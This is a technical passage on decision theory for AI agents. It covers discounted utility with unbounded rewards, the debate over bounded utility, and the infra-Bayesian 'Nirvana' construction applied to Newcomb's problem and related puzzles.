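Most guarantees that discounting provides assume that every reward lies between two fixed bounds. Many natural rewards, such as the number of coins an agent owns each day, have no upper bound. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020), in *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform*, observe that almost all reward functions in applied economics are unbounded. Discounting can still give a finite utility, but only if the rewards grow slowly enough compared with how fast the weights shrink.

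### How fast rewards can grow

The root test from calculus shows how fast rewards can grow, for a given γ, while their discounted sum stays finite. Let r_n be the reward at step n, and suppose that its nth root approaches a number L as n grows. The nth root of the discounted reward γ^n r_n then approaches γL. If γL is below 1, meaning γ < 1/L, the discounted rewards eventually shrink at least as fast as the powers of some number below 1, so their sum is finite. If γL is above 1, infinitely many discounted rewards exceed 1, so the sum is infinite.

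Suppose the reward at step n is n+1. The nth root of n+1 approaches 1, so utility is finite for every γ below 1. To find its value, we can split the rewards 1, 2, 3, ... into a reward of 1 forever from step 0, another reward of 1 forever from step 1, and so on. The part that begins at step k is worth γ^k, so

U_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1−γ)

A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted utility of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. This utility grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

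If the reward is 1.05^n, then L = 1.05. The discounted rewards form a geometric series with ratio 1.05γ, so U_γ = (1−γ)/(1−1.05γ). This is about 1.82 at γ = 0.9, but the sum diverges once γ reaches 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

If the reward at step n is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), its nth root grows without limit, so no γ above 0 is low enough to keep the total discounted reward finite. Each discounted reward is nγ times the previous one, so the discounted rewards grow once n exceeds 1/γ. Even at γ = 0.1, the discounted reward is about 0.0004 at step 10, 0.02 at step 20 and 265 at step 30.

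| Reward at step n | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.05^n | 1.05 | 1.82 | 20 | infinite |
| n! | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If the reward at step n can be anything from 0 to n+1, utility is at most 1/(1−γ). So at a fixed γ, a utility function can be bounded even though the rewards have no upper limit.

### Finite utility for every history, infinite on average

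A limit on the growth of rewards along each history does not guarantee a finite expected utility. The standard counterexample is the St Petersburg gamble, the one-day gamble described earlier. It pays 2^k coins with probability 2^−k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its expected reward is infinite. Discounting doesn't make the expected utility finite if the machine pays at step 1, because it multiplies every prize by the same factor, (1−γ)γ.

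Discounting does help if larger prizes take longer to arrive. Suppose the machine tosses a fair coin at every step from step 1 on, pays 2^n coins if the first heads comes at step n, and then pays nothing more. The prizes and their probabilities are the same as before, but the prize 2^n now has weight (1−γ)γ^n. Expected utility is therefore

(1−γ) Σ 2^−n · γ^n · 2^n = (1−γ)(γ + γ² + γ³ + ...) = γ

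At γ = 0.9 the gamble is worth exactly 0.9. Utility is still unbounded, since a prize at step n is worth 0.1 × 1.8^n, which is about 36 at step 10 and 12,700 at step 20.

For a given γ, whether expected utility is finite depends on how fast the expected reward grows from step to step. If the prize at step n were 4^n, the expected reward at that step would be 2^n, and expected utility would be finite only for γ below 1/2. Each history would still have finite utility at every γ, because it contains at most one prize.

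As γ approaches 1, the delayed gamble's utility in any given history goes to 0, because the single prize loses its weight. Yet its expected utility goes to 1, the value of a coin every day forever. This can't happen when rewards have a common bound, because utilities are then bounded too, and if they go to 0 in every history, so does expected utility.

### Measuring values against a weight

Dynamic programming finds the best policies by calculating how good each situation is, and it has a standard method for handling unbounded rewards. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (Toda, 2023) credits this method to Lippman and Wessels. The method describes the agent's situation by a state, which contains everything in the past that affects future rewards and observations. If necessary, the state can be the whole history.

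The method gives each state s a weight w(s) of at least 1, which shows how large the rewards and values there may be. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, requires two constants, r̄ and λ, such that

- the reward for any action in state s has size at most r̄·w(s)
- the expected weight of the next state is at most λ·w(s), whatever the agent does
- γλ is below 1.

Under these conditions, the expected weight after n steps is at most λ^n times the initial weight w(s). The expected reward at step n is therefore at most r̄λ^n w(s), and the expected discounted sum (without the factor 1−γ) is at most r̄·w(s)/(1−γλ). The expected weight can grow as long as γλ < 1.

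For the reward 1.05^n, the weight 1.05^n gives λ = 1.05 and the same limit on γ as the root test. For the reward n+1, the weight n+1 would require λ = 2 and γ below 1/2, because it doubles between steps 0 and 1. The weight n+10 never grows by more than 10% in a step, so λ = 1.1 is enough, and γλ = 0.99 at γ = 0.9. More patient agents need a constant larger than 10. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) lists two common weights for other problems: 1 plus a power of the distance from some fixed state, and 1 plus a logarithm of that distance.

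No weight meets the conditions for the immediate St Petersburg gamble, because the expected weight of the next state would be infinite. The delayed gamble does meet them at γ = 0.9. A suitable weight is 10·2^n if the agent is still waiting after step n, 2^n if the prize arrives at step n, and 1 afterwards. From a waiting state, the expected next weight is ½·2^(n+1) + ½·10·2^(n+1) = 11·2^n, which is 1.1 times the current weight, so λ = 1.1 again.

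The conditions also make it possible to calculate the best values. Given a guess V at the best value obtainable from each state, the Bellman operator T produces a new guess:

(TV)(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of r(s,a) + γ × the expected V of the next state

Rawat states a theorem that, among functions whose size is at most some fixed multiple of w, exactly one function V* satisfies TV* = V*. Repeated updates starting from any of these functions converge to V*.

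To see why, take two guesses that differ by at most d·w(s) in every state s. If the agent takes the same action under both, the rewards cancel. The expected values of the next state differ by at most d times its expected weight, which is at most dλ·w(s). Discounting reduces this to γλd·w(s). Choosing the best action can't widen the gap, because the best action under one guess is also available under the other. Each update therefore shrinks the gap, measured relative to w, to at most γλ times its previous size. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeating the update leads to a single function that further updates don't change.

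With bounded rewards and γ = 0.9, cutting the error to 1% takes at most 44 updates. With λ = 1.1, the guaranteed maximum rises to 459, the same as for a bounded problem with γ = 0.99. Toda explains this by dividing all rewards and values by the weight w, which gives an ordinary bounded problem. The discount for each transition is then γ times the new state's weight divided by the old state's weight.

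The growth limit can be stricter than necessary because it applies in every state. Suppose rewards grow by 15% after a day of expansion and shrink by 5% after a day of recession, and each day is equally likely to be either. If the weight depends only on the size of the rewards, λ must be 1.15, so γ must be below 0.87. But rewards grow by only 5% on average, so Toda's weaker condition allows any γ below 0.952. When expansions and recessions tend to last, the condition uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix instead of a simple average. In a savings problem, Toda shows that this condition is sufficient and almost necessary.

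For an agent using the worst-case rule, the same λ must work in every environment in the set. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) has a similar condition for a game between two players with opposed interests. Its growth limit holds for every pair of actions the players might choose, and λ times the largest discount factor in any state must be below 1.

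### Rewards with no lower limit

The weight method is less useful when rewards can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent earns at least 1 coin every day, can save coins, and gets a reward of −1/c when it spends c coins. Its rewards never exceed 0, but it can spend as little as it likes, so even in a single state its rewards have no lower limit. No finite weight for that state can satisfy the first condition.

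Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving today's reward out of the function they calculate. They replace V with g, the discounted expected value of everything after today's reward. In the example, the agent can spend its whole wage every day from tomorrow on and receive a reward of at least −1 each day. At γ = 0.9, the best value of g therefore lies between −9 and 0, however little the agent spends today. g stays bounded as it is updated, and each update multiplies the error by at most γ. The agent then chooses the action that maximises today's reward plus g.

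The method relies on the agent's ability to recover tomorrow. If wages could be so close to zero that the expected value of −1/wage was minus infinity, an agent with no savings would have no lower limit on its future value. *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below* (Ma and Stachurski, 2019) gives a general version that also covers rewards with no upper limit. It keeps the growth limit on w but uses w only to limit how large the best reward in each state can be. The expected best reward at the next step must have a lower limit. Errors then shrink by a factor of γλ with each update, and a best policy exists if there is always an action that attains the maximum.

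Ma and Stachurski warn that the Bellman equation can have several solutions when rewards are unbounded below. False solutions can exist even when every reward is 0. Suppose a machine gives no reward but displays a positive number x that is multiplied by 1/0.9 each day. At γ = 0.9, the true value of every state is 0, but V(x) = x also satisfies the equation, because 0 + 0.9 × (x/0.9) = x. This solution assigns today's state a positive value only because it assigns tomorrow's state a larger one. The theorem excludes it because a weight proportional to x would have λ = 1/0.9, making γλ equal to 1.

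### What fails without a growth limit

When γλ is below 1, the expected discounted reward from step t onward is at most a constant times (γλ)^t for every policy. This bound replaces γ^t in the earlier proof that a best policy exists when there are finitely many actions and observations. Without such a bound for all policies, the postponement problem can return despite discounting. Suppose an agent can act once, and acting at step k gives a reward of 2^k. At γ = 0.9, this reward has a discounted value of 0.1 × 1.8^k, so each step of waiting raises the value by 80%, but an agent that never acts gets nothing. As in the undiscounted problem, there is no best policy and utility isn't continuous.

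The smallest possible λ in this problem is 2, so the growth condition requires γ to be below 1/2. At γ = 0.4, acting at step k is worth 0.6 × 0.8^k, so the agent should act as early as it can. If the reward grows more slowly, so that acting at step k gives a reward of k, a best policy exists at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, steps 9 and 10 tie for best.

Results about the limit as γ approaches 1 are harder to extend to unbounded rewards. If the best policy earns 1.05^n, its utility is infinite from γ ≈ 0.952 on, so regret becomes infinite or undefined before γ gets near 1. With rewards of n+1, utility is finite at every γ < 1, but early mistakes no longer become negligible as γ increases. Suppose the agent wastes the first step and receives 0, 1, 2, ... instead of 1, 2, 3, .... It loses 1 at every step, so its regret is exactly 1 at every γ. When rewards can't exceed 1, regret can be that large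 only if the agent never receives any reward. As a fraction of the best utility, however, the loss is 1−γ, which goes to 0, so a definition of learning based on relative regret would still work here.

The earlier proof that a Bayes-optimal family learns every learnable class would also need changing, because it relies on regret never exceeding 1. If hypothesis k has probability 2^−k and a possible regret of 2^k, the unlikely hypotheses could together contribute an infinite amount to the average regret.

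### The case for bounded utility

A growth condition on rewards restricts the environments the agent considers. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) studies an agent that considers all computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate. The agent gives each environment a probability no lower than some positive number that a program can calculate, such as 2^−i for the ith program. Its utility depends on its infinite sequence of observations and has no upper limit. For any number m, a program can find a finite sequence of observations that guarantees a utility above m.

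Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that outputs a number N, there is an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent observations with a utility of at least N, whatever the agent does. This environment's probability is at least some computable function of the program's place in the list, but the highest utility among such environments grows as fast as B. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to expected utility, so it must be infinite or undefined for every policy. Learning doesn't help, because there are similar environments that first reproduce everything the agent has already seen.

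If utility is unbounded in both directions in this way, its expectation is always undefined. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a simpler setting, that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Discounting prevents this result only when it makes utility bounded, as it does, for example, if the reward at step n is never above n+1. If the reward at a single step has no limit, some environments will give an enormous reward at the next step, and discounting will hardly reduce it. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the result: a utility function that depends on more than the agent's observations, a utility function that no program can calculate, a smaller class of environments, or a bounded utility function, which he calls perhaps the simplest. The weight method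 uses a smaller class of environments.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from assumptions about an agent's preferences over lotteries, including lotteries with infinitely many prizes. The argument requires no particular probabilities over environments, or even that the agent has a utility function. Suppose that the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A, and that if every prize in a lottery is replaced with one it prefers, it prefers the new lottery. Suppose also that there is an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, such as 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

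| Prize | Probability | Replacement | Average value of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | even chance of 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | even chance of 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | even chance of 0 or 7 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1/16 | even chance of 0 or 15 | 7.5 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |

Every replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the new lottery gives the prize 1 with probability 1/4, the prize 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, exactly as the old one does. The two lotteries are the same, so the agent would have to prefer a lottery to itself.

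The trouble gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has the prizes 1, −3, 7, −15, 31, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, .... The prizes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 0.875, −0.9375, 0.96875, ... to the average. Adding these contributions in pairs from the beginning gives only negative amounts, which suggests that the lottery is worse than nothing. But if the first is left on its own and the rest are added in pairs, all the amounts are positive, which suggests that the lottery is better than nothing.

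Christiano considers several ways to avoid the contradiction. An agent could treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but it wouldn't care whether every outcome of such a lottery came with an extra dollar. It could ignore small probabilities, but combining several lotteries might reverse its preferences, even when there are only finitely many prizes. Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utility is by far the easiest solution. For someone committed to unbounded utility, he suggests giving up preferences over probability distributions altogether.

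Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, identify another problem with unbounded utility. Their coherence conditions forbid indifference between certain St Petersburg gambles that have the same prizes and probabilities. For example, let Z be the prize of a St Petersburg gamble, and suppose two tickets depend on a separate fair coin. One pays 2 on heads and 2Z on tails, and the other pays 2Z on heads and 2 on tails. Each ticket alone has the same prizes and probabilities as Z. But together they always pay 2Z + 2, which is 2 more than two copies of Z, so an agent can't consistently value both tickets the same as Z.

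Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe how such preferences can lead to a sure loss. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers to swap it for a separate but equivalent ticket, B, plus 100 dollars. The swap seems worth the trip, so Lin pays 50 dollars for a ride. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid 16 dollars. A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have refused whatever finite amount B had paid, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

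Lin could avoid the trip by predicting her refusal, but Russell and Isaacs construct a variant in which an agent that makes such predictions pays 50 dollars to avoid free information. They argue that preferences should obey a countable version of the sure-thing principle. If an agent prefers B to A given each possible answer to a question, it should prefer B to A before learning the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. The usual arguments for the finite version, that agents shouldn't choose needless losses or pay to avoid information, also apply to the countable version.

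This principle rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, compared with some fixed baseline. Bounded utility satisfies the principle but isn't required by it, because the principle also permits some preferences in which one outcome is infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs find several other arguments for a bound unconvincing. They distrust the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge prize, since people are bad at judging large numbers. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

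### The case against a bound

Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, objects that a bounded utility function requires absurd neglect of the distant future. He argues that an agent with such a function should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness would start late enough. The argument assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever happens later.

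An agent with bounded rewards and a fixed γ does make this trade, and the date can be fairly near. Suppose each step is a day, a day of utter happiness has a reward of 1, and the bar adds 0.01 to today's reward. Without the factor 1−γ, the thousand years are worth almost γ^t/(1−γ) if they start on day t. At γ = 0.999, this value falls below 0.01 after about 11,500 days, or 32 years. The date is later for a higher γ, but it exists for any γ below 1.

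Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give another example, in which Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded utility function can represent them if the dollar always has the same positive value. Russell and Isaacs agree that the preferences seem reasonable, and admit that they don't know how to reconcile this with their own arguments. If Methuselah keeps these preferences, there is a gamble he would accept in exchange for any finite lifespan, even though the gamble is certain to give him a finite lifespan too. He can then fall into the same trap as Lin.

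A reply to Christiano quotes the slogan that the utility function is "not up for grabs". On this view, a contradiction in the theory doesn't show that a person eventually stops caring about additional years of life. Christiano also accepts that unbounded utility is a statement about preferences, so a theorist may not be entitled to reject it.

Another option is to change the axioms. Leonard Savage's axioms, a classic foundation for expected utility, imply that utility is bounded. Wakker (1993) removes this restriction in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* with a condition called truncation-continuity. The resulting theory can handle normal distributions and any other distribution with a finite average. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes new axioms that hold in every case where Savage's do, and also in some cases with unbounded utility.

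Several commenters on Christiano's post similarly blame gambles with no finite expectation rather than unbounded utility itself. An agent that considers only gambles with finite expected utility can combine finitely many of them, or learn that an event with positive probability has occurred, and the result will still have finite expected utility. Combining infinitely many can produce a St Petersburg gamble, so the agent must reject some of these combinations. One proposal is to make the probability of an outcome fall as its stakes rise. Christiano doubts that such a penalty describes reasonable beliefs, and says that his own probabilities for the number of happy people in the universe already have an infinite average. Whether an agent can keep unbounded utility therefore depends on its beliefs. Its expected utilities are finite if it knows a limit on how fast rewards can grow and its discounting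 outpaces that growth, but a prior over all computable environments includes no such limit.

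## Nirvana as an outcome of infinite reward

The rewards considered so far were all finite, even when they had no upper limit. Nirvana, the special outcome in infra-Bayesianism, can count as infinite reward, but the agent never expects to receive it. Nirvana rules out certain cases so that an agent following the worst-case rule chooses sensibly when someone else can predict its policy.

### Environments that react to the policy

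In a policy-dependent environment, the probabilities for the next observation can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the history and the latest action. The environments considered so far could react only to what the agent had actually done. Aryal and colleagues mention cases where this is not enough, such as a self-driving car whose driving style others anticipate. If other drivers know that the car always gives way, they may cut in front of it before it has done anything.

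The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Yet one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

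The worst-case rule compares policies across a set of ordinary environments, which can't depend on the policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore turn the policy-dependent environment into such a set by writing each possible policy into it as a fixed prediction. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then becomes two ordinary environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box.

| Policy | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
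|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent should now two-box because the table includes cases where the predictor is wrong. Kosoy and Appel remove the influence of these cases by adding another rule. If the agent acts against the prediction written into the environment, its next observation is Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward and ends the history.

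| Policy | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst environment for each policy is now the one that predicts it correctly, so the rule selects one-boxing. This works because the formula takes the minimum after the agent has chosen its policy. To keep utility between 0 and 1, we can divide the dollar amounts by 1,001,000, which makes one-boxing worth about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001.

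The predictor may also make mistakes. Suppose it correctly reads the policy written into the environment with probability q. The agent goes to Nirvana if it acts against that policy, but a misreading by the predictor does not by itself send the agent there. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1−q) × $1,000,000. At q = 0.9, these values are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing is better whenever q is above 0.5005.

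Aryal and colleagues also built a working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which they describe as the first. They report that it picks the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperforms agents based on classical decision theories.

### Why the reward is infinite

A finite reward is enough in Newcomb's problem because a mispredicted agent is certain to contradict the prediction immediately. Any reward above $1,000 for doing so would make one-boxing the better choice, and a reward of at least $1,000,000 would also give both policies their correct values.

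In other problems, a wrong prediction harms the agent long before the agent can contradict it, and the agent may never get the chance. Suppose a predictor gives the agent a coin today only if it predicts that the agent will act in a certain way on day t, in a situation that arises with probability p. If Murphy picks an environment with the wrong prediction, the agent doesn't get today's coin but reaches Nirvana on day t with probability p.

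Let L be the loss from the wrong prediction and M the reward for reaching Nirvana, and leave out the factor 1−γ from both. The chance of Nirvana adds pγ^t M to the agent's expected utility. The wrong prediction is therefore better for the agent than the correct one, so that Murphy avoids it, only if

M > L / (pγ^t)

The table shows how large M must be when L is one coin today.

| Probability p | Day t | Prize needed at γ = 0.9 | Prize needed at γ = 0.99 |
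|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.8 million | 273 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | about 6 × 10^47 | 2.3 million |

Each problem has a finite M that is large enough, but no single M works for every problem, because p can be arbitrarily small and t arbitrarily large. The version of Nirvana that gives a reward of 1 forever also has finite value, and Kosoy and Appel accept that it covers fewer problems.

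Discounting can't make an infinite reward finite, because pγ^t · ∞ is infinite for any probability p above 0, any discount factor γ above 0 and any date t. This is usually a reason to keep infinite rewards out of a utility function, but here it lets one rule cover small probabilities and distant dates.

### Why the agent never expects infinite reward

An agent that averages over environments would behave differently in the second Newcomb table. If it gave each prediction some positive probability, one-boxing and two-boxing would both have infinite expected utility, and the amounts of money would make no difference. Pascal's Wager leads to the same kind of tie. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues against Pascal that almost anything a person does has some chance of leading them to believe in God, so almost anything has infinite expected utility.

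In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) base a theory of infinite values on John Conway's surreal numbers and apply it to Pascal's wager. The surreal numbers include infinite numbers that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, so half of an infinite number is smaller than the number itself. An averaging agent could then rank its options by their chances of infinite reward, but this would give the wrong ranking in Newcomb's problem, where infinite reward helps only if the agent doesn't pursue it. If the agent thought the predictor had probably forecast one-boxing, it would two-box to reach Nirvana.

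Under the worst-case rule, the agent has no reason to pursue Nirvana, because Murphy never picks an environment that gives the policy any chance of Nirvana if another is available. The value of a policy is therefore its worst case among the environments where it has no chance of Nirvana. U_γ stays between 0 and 1 in these environments, so the infinite reward affects which environments count but never enters the values that the agent compares across policies.

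Giving Nirvana infinite reward works only if every policy has at least one Nirvana-free case, and Kosoy and Appel make that a condition on every hypothesis. Suppose someone sets up Newcomb's problem but leaves out the environment where the predictor expects two-boxing. Two-boxing then leads to Nirvana in the only remaining environment, so its worst-case reward is infinite. The agent therefore two-boxes for a reward that doesn't exist and gets $1,000.

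The condition must hold for each hypothesis separately, because the agent takes the worst case within each one and then averages across them. If a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million gave some policy an infinite worst case, that policy's average would also be infinite, which would bring back Pascal's problem. A further condition applies to plans for only the first few steps. Roughly, if Nirvana is bound to become possible later whatever the agent does, the hypothesis must already treat it as having happened.

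The sign of the infinity has to match the decision rule. A best-case rule could handle Newcomb's problem by assigning minus infinity to contradicted predictions, since taking the maximum would then rule them out. Under the worst-case rule, minus infinity would make every policy worth minus infinity, because Murphy could always pick a wrong prediction. Kosoy prefers the worst-case rule because it gives the agent a lower bound on its expected utility whenever its hypothesis is true, and the best-case rule provides no similar guarantee.

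### What the infinity costs

Infinite reward complicates how an agent updates its beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent has to keep track of the utility it would have received if it had observed something else. Aryal and colleagues describe the object that records this, called an affine measure. It values a function f of the history at

λE_μ[f] + b

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor that shrinks as observations rule histories out, and b is the expected utility from the ruled-out branches.

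The number b matters in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that considers only the branch it is in will refuse. This includes an evidential decision theory agent, which treats its own actions as evidence and one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

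The infra-Bayesian agent pays. If the environment predicted payment, b is $5,000 after tails, and paying lowers the total to $4,950. Refusing would contradict the prediction and lead to Nirvana. If the environment predicted refusal, b is 0, so refusing is worth 0, while paying leads to Nirvana. The worst cases after tails are therefore $4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as before the toss.

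Suppose the coin lands heads, the agent's policy is to pay on tails, and the environment predicted that the agent would refuse. The tails branch, which the toss has ruled out, gave the agent a 50% chance of Nirvana, so b would have to be infinite. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by discarding any case with a chance of Nirvana in a branch that the observation rules out. Murphy would not have picked such a case before the toss, so the agent loses nothing by discarding it.

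The theory also uses measures that assign negative amounts to some histories. A negative amount on Nirvana, multiplied by the infinite reward, would give minus infinity, so Murphy would always choose it. Kosoy and Appel therefore forbid negative amounts on Nirvana, which requires changes to several other definitions. To combine hypotheses into a prior, they also have to remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, combine the hypotheses, and then put Nirvana back. They expected most of these complications to disappear if Nirvana had a finite reward, but chose the infinite version because it covers more decision problems.

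A more serious restriction is that the agent's policy can't be random. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability 0.999999 and two-boxes otherwise. Whichever action the environment predicts, the agent has some chance of contradicting it and reaching Nirvana, so this policy has infinite expected utility in both environments. The agent would therefore always prefer a little randomness to none. Having the environment predict probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because no single action contradicts a prediction that the agent will one-box half the time.

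The restriction matters because the worst-case rule sometimes favours random choices. In the earlier example with one good lever and one useless lever, choosing at random on the first day raised the guaranteed utility from 0.9 to 0.95. Kosoy and Appel address this by making the source of randomness part of the environment. A deterministic agent can choose to consult a random number generator and then act on the result. The hypothesis can specify whether the generator is fair, whether using it carries a penalty and whether a predictor can read it. This approach can represent an agent with no source of randomness better than a policy that can always randomise, but the agent can no longer assume that it has private randomness.

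### When a prediction cannot be proved wrong

The construction fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. In Kosoy and Appel's version, one box always holds $1. The other holds $100 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box when it sees that the box is full, and is empty otherwise.

A policy now specifies an action for each of two situations. We write 21 for the policy of taking two boxes if the larger one is empty and one box if it is full, and name the other policies in the same way. If the predictor never makes mistakes, the outcomes are as follows.

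| Policy | 11 predicted | 12 predicted | 21 predicted | 22 predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $100 | $0 | $100 | ∞ | $0 |
| 12 | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | ∞ | $0 |
| 21 | $100 | ∞ | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| 22 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | $1 |

Policy 21 should be worth $100, but its worst case is only $1, the same as policy 22's. Murphy can pick the environment that predicts 22. The larger box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, and the agent never sees one, so it cannot contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana.

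A small chance of error removes the problem. If the predictor does the opposite of what it intended with probability 1%, both situations have a positive probability, so any wrong prediction gives the agent some chance of Nirvana. Murphy can then choose only correct predictions. Policy 21 is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01, and policy 22 is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.

The agent could also create the uncertainty itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. The environment would then predict the agent's intentions and send it to Nirvana if an intention contradicted the prediction.

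Perfect prediction alone doesn't cause the failure. Suppose a blackmailer predicts perfectly and threatens only agents who would pay. After a threat, paying costs $10 and refusing costs $50. If the agent's policy is to refuse but the environment predicts that it will pay, the threat arrives, the agent refuses, and it reaches Nirvana. Murphy therefore has to choose an environment that predicts the refusal, so no threat arrives and the agent loses nothing. An agent that would pay loses $10 in the worst case. Refusing is the better policy because it prevents the threat, even though it costs more than paying once a threat has arrived.

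In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent gives up a dollar in a good situation to make that situation possible. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to keep the dollar, the situation never arises, so the agent can't prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if the agent always has some chance of proving a prediction wrong when the error would hurt it. Counterfactual mugging and the original Newcomb's problem are pseudocausal. The transparent version is also pseudocausal if the predictor has some chance of making a mistake.

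### Infinitesimal probabilities

The failure comes from a discontinuity in expected utility at an error rate of zero. Suppose the agent follows policy 21 and the environment sometimes wrongly predicts 22. At an error rate of 1%, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, taking only that box and reaching Nirvana, so its expected utility is infinite. It remains infinite at any smaller positive error rate, but at exactly zero the agent gets $1.

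This limit matters even if the agent is sure that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent knows only that the error rate is above zero and at most 1%, no environment in its set has an error rate of zero. But the theory requires sets to contain their limits, so environments with an error rate of zero must be added, which brings back the bad case.

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to record whether Nirvana is possible separately from how probable it is. A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labeled "possible". One with zero probability may have either label. If it is labeled "possible", they write its probability as 0+, an infinitesimal. Any possible Nirvana counts as infinite value, even if its probability is 0+.

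In the example, the limit now has an empty box with probability 1, and a full box followed by Nirvana with probability 0+. Its value is infinite, as in every case before it, so Murphy avoids it. This leaves each policy with only the environment that predicts it correctly. The values are $100 for policies 11 and 21, $0 for 12 and $1 for 22.

Surmeasures also need a new definition of distance. If a history ending in Nirvana at step t is possible under one surmeasure and impossible under another, the two are at least γ^t apart, however similar their probabilities are. (As before, this γ belongs to the distance, not to the utility function.) A sequence of surmeasures under which this history is possible therefore can't converge to one under which it is impossible.

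The infinite value at 0+ is a stipulation and does not follow from multiplying the probability by the reward. In the surreal numbers that Chen and Rubio use, an infinitesimal times an infinite number can equal 1, so an infinitesimal chance of infinite reward could be worth less than a dollar.

With surmeasures, the construction covers every policy-dependent environment in which changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem every day. The condition allows a predictor that fills today's box only if it expects one-boxing for the next 100 days, but rules out one that fills it only if it expects one-boxing forever. With the second predictor, a policy of one-boxing for a million days and then two-boxing would leave today's box empty. Kosoy and Appel need this condition to guarantee that a best policy exists, and it helps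 for much the same reason that discounting did earlier.

If several policy-dependent environments meet the condition at a common rate, the construction selects the same policies as applying the worst-case rule to them directly. For a single such environment, it gives the same result as updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies in advance instead of choosing each action after the latest observation.

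Kosoy has since questioned whether an agent should succeed at transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. A learning agent has to discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out. An agent whose policy is to two-box would never see a full box if its hypothesis were true, so seeing one would give it good reason to abandon the hypothesis instead of continuing to act on it. Kosoy suspects that no learning agent can succeed at every problem of this kind, but has not proved it.

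### Is the construction artificial?

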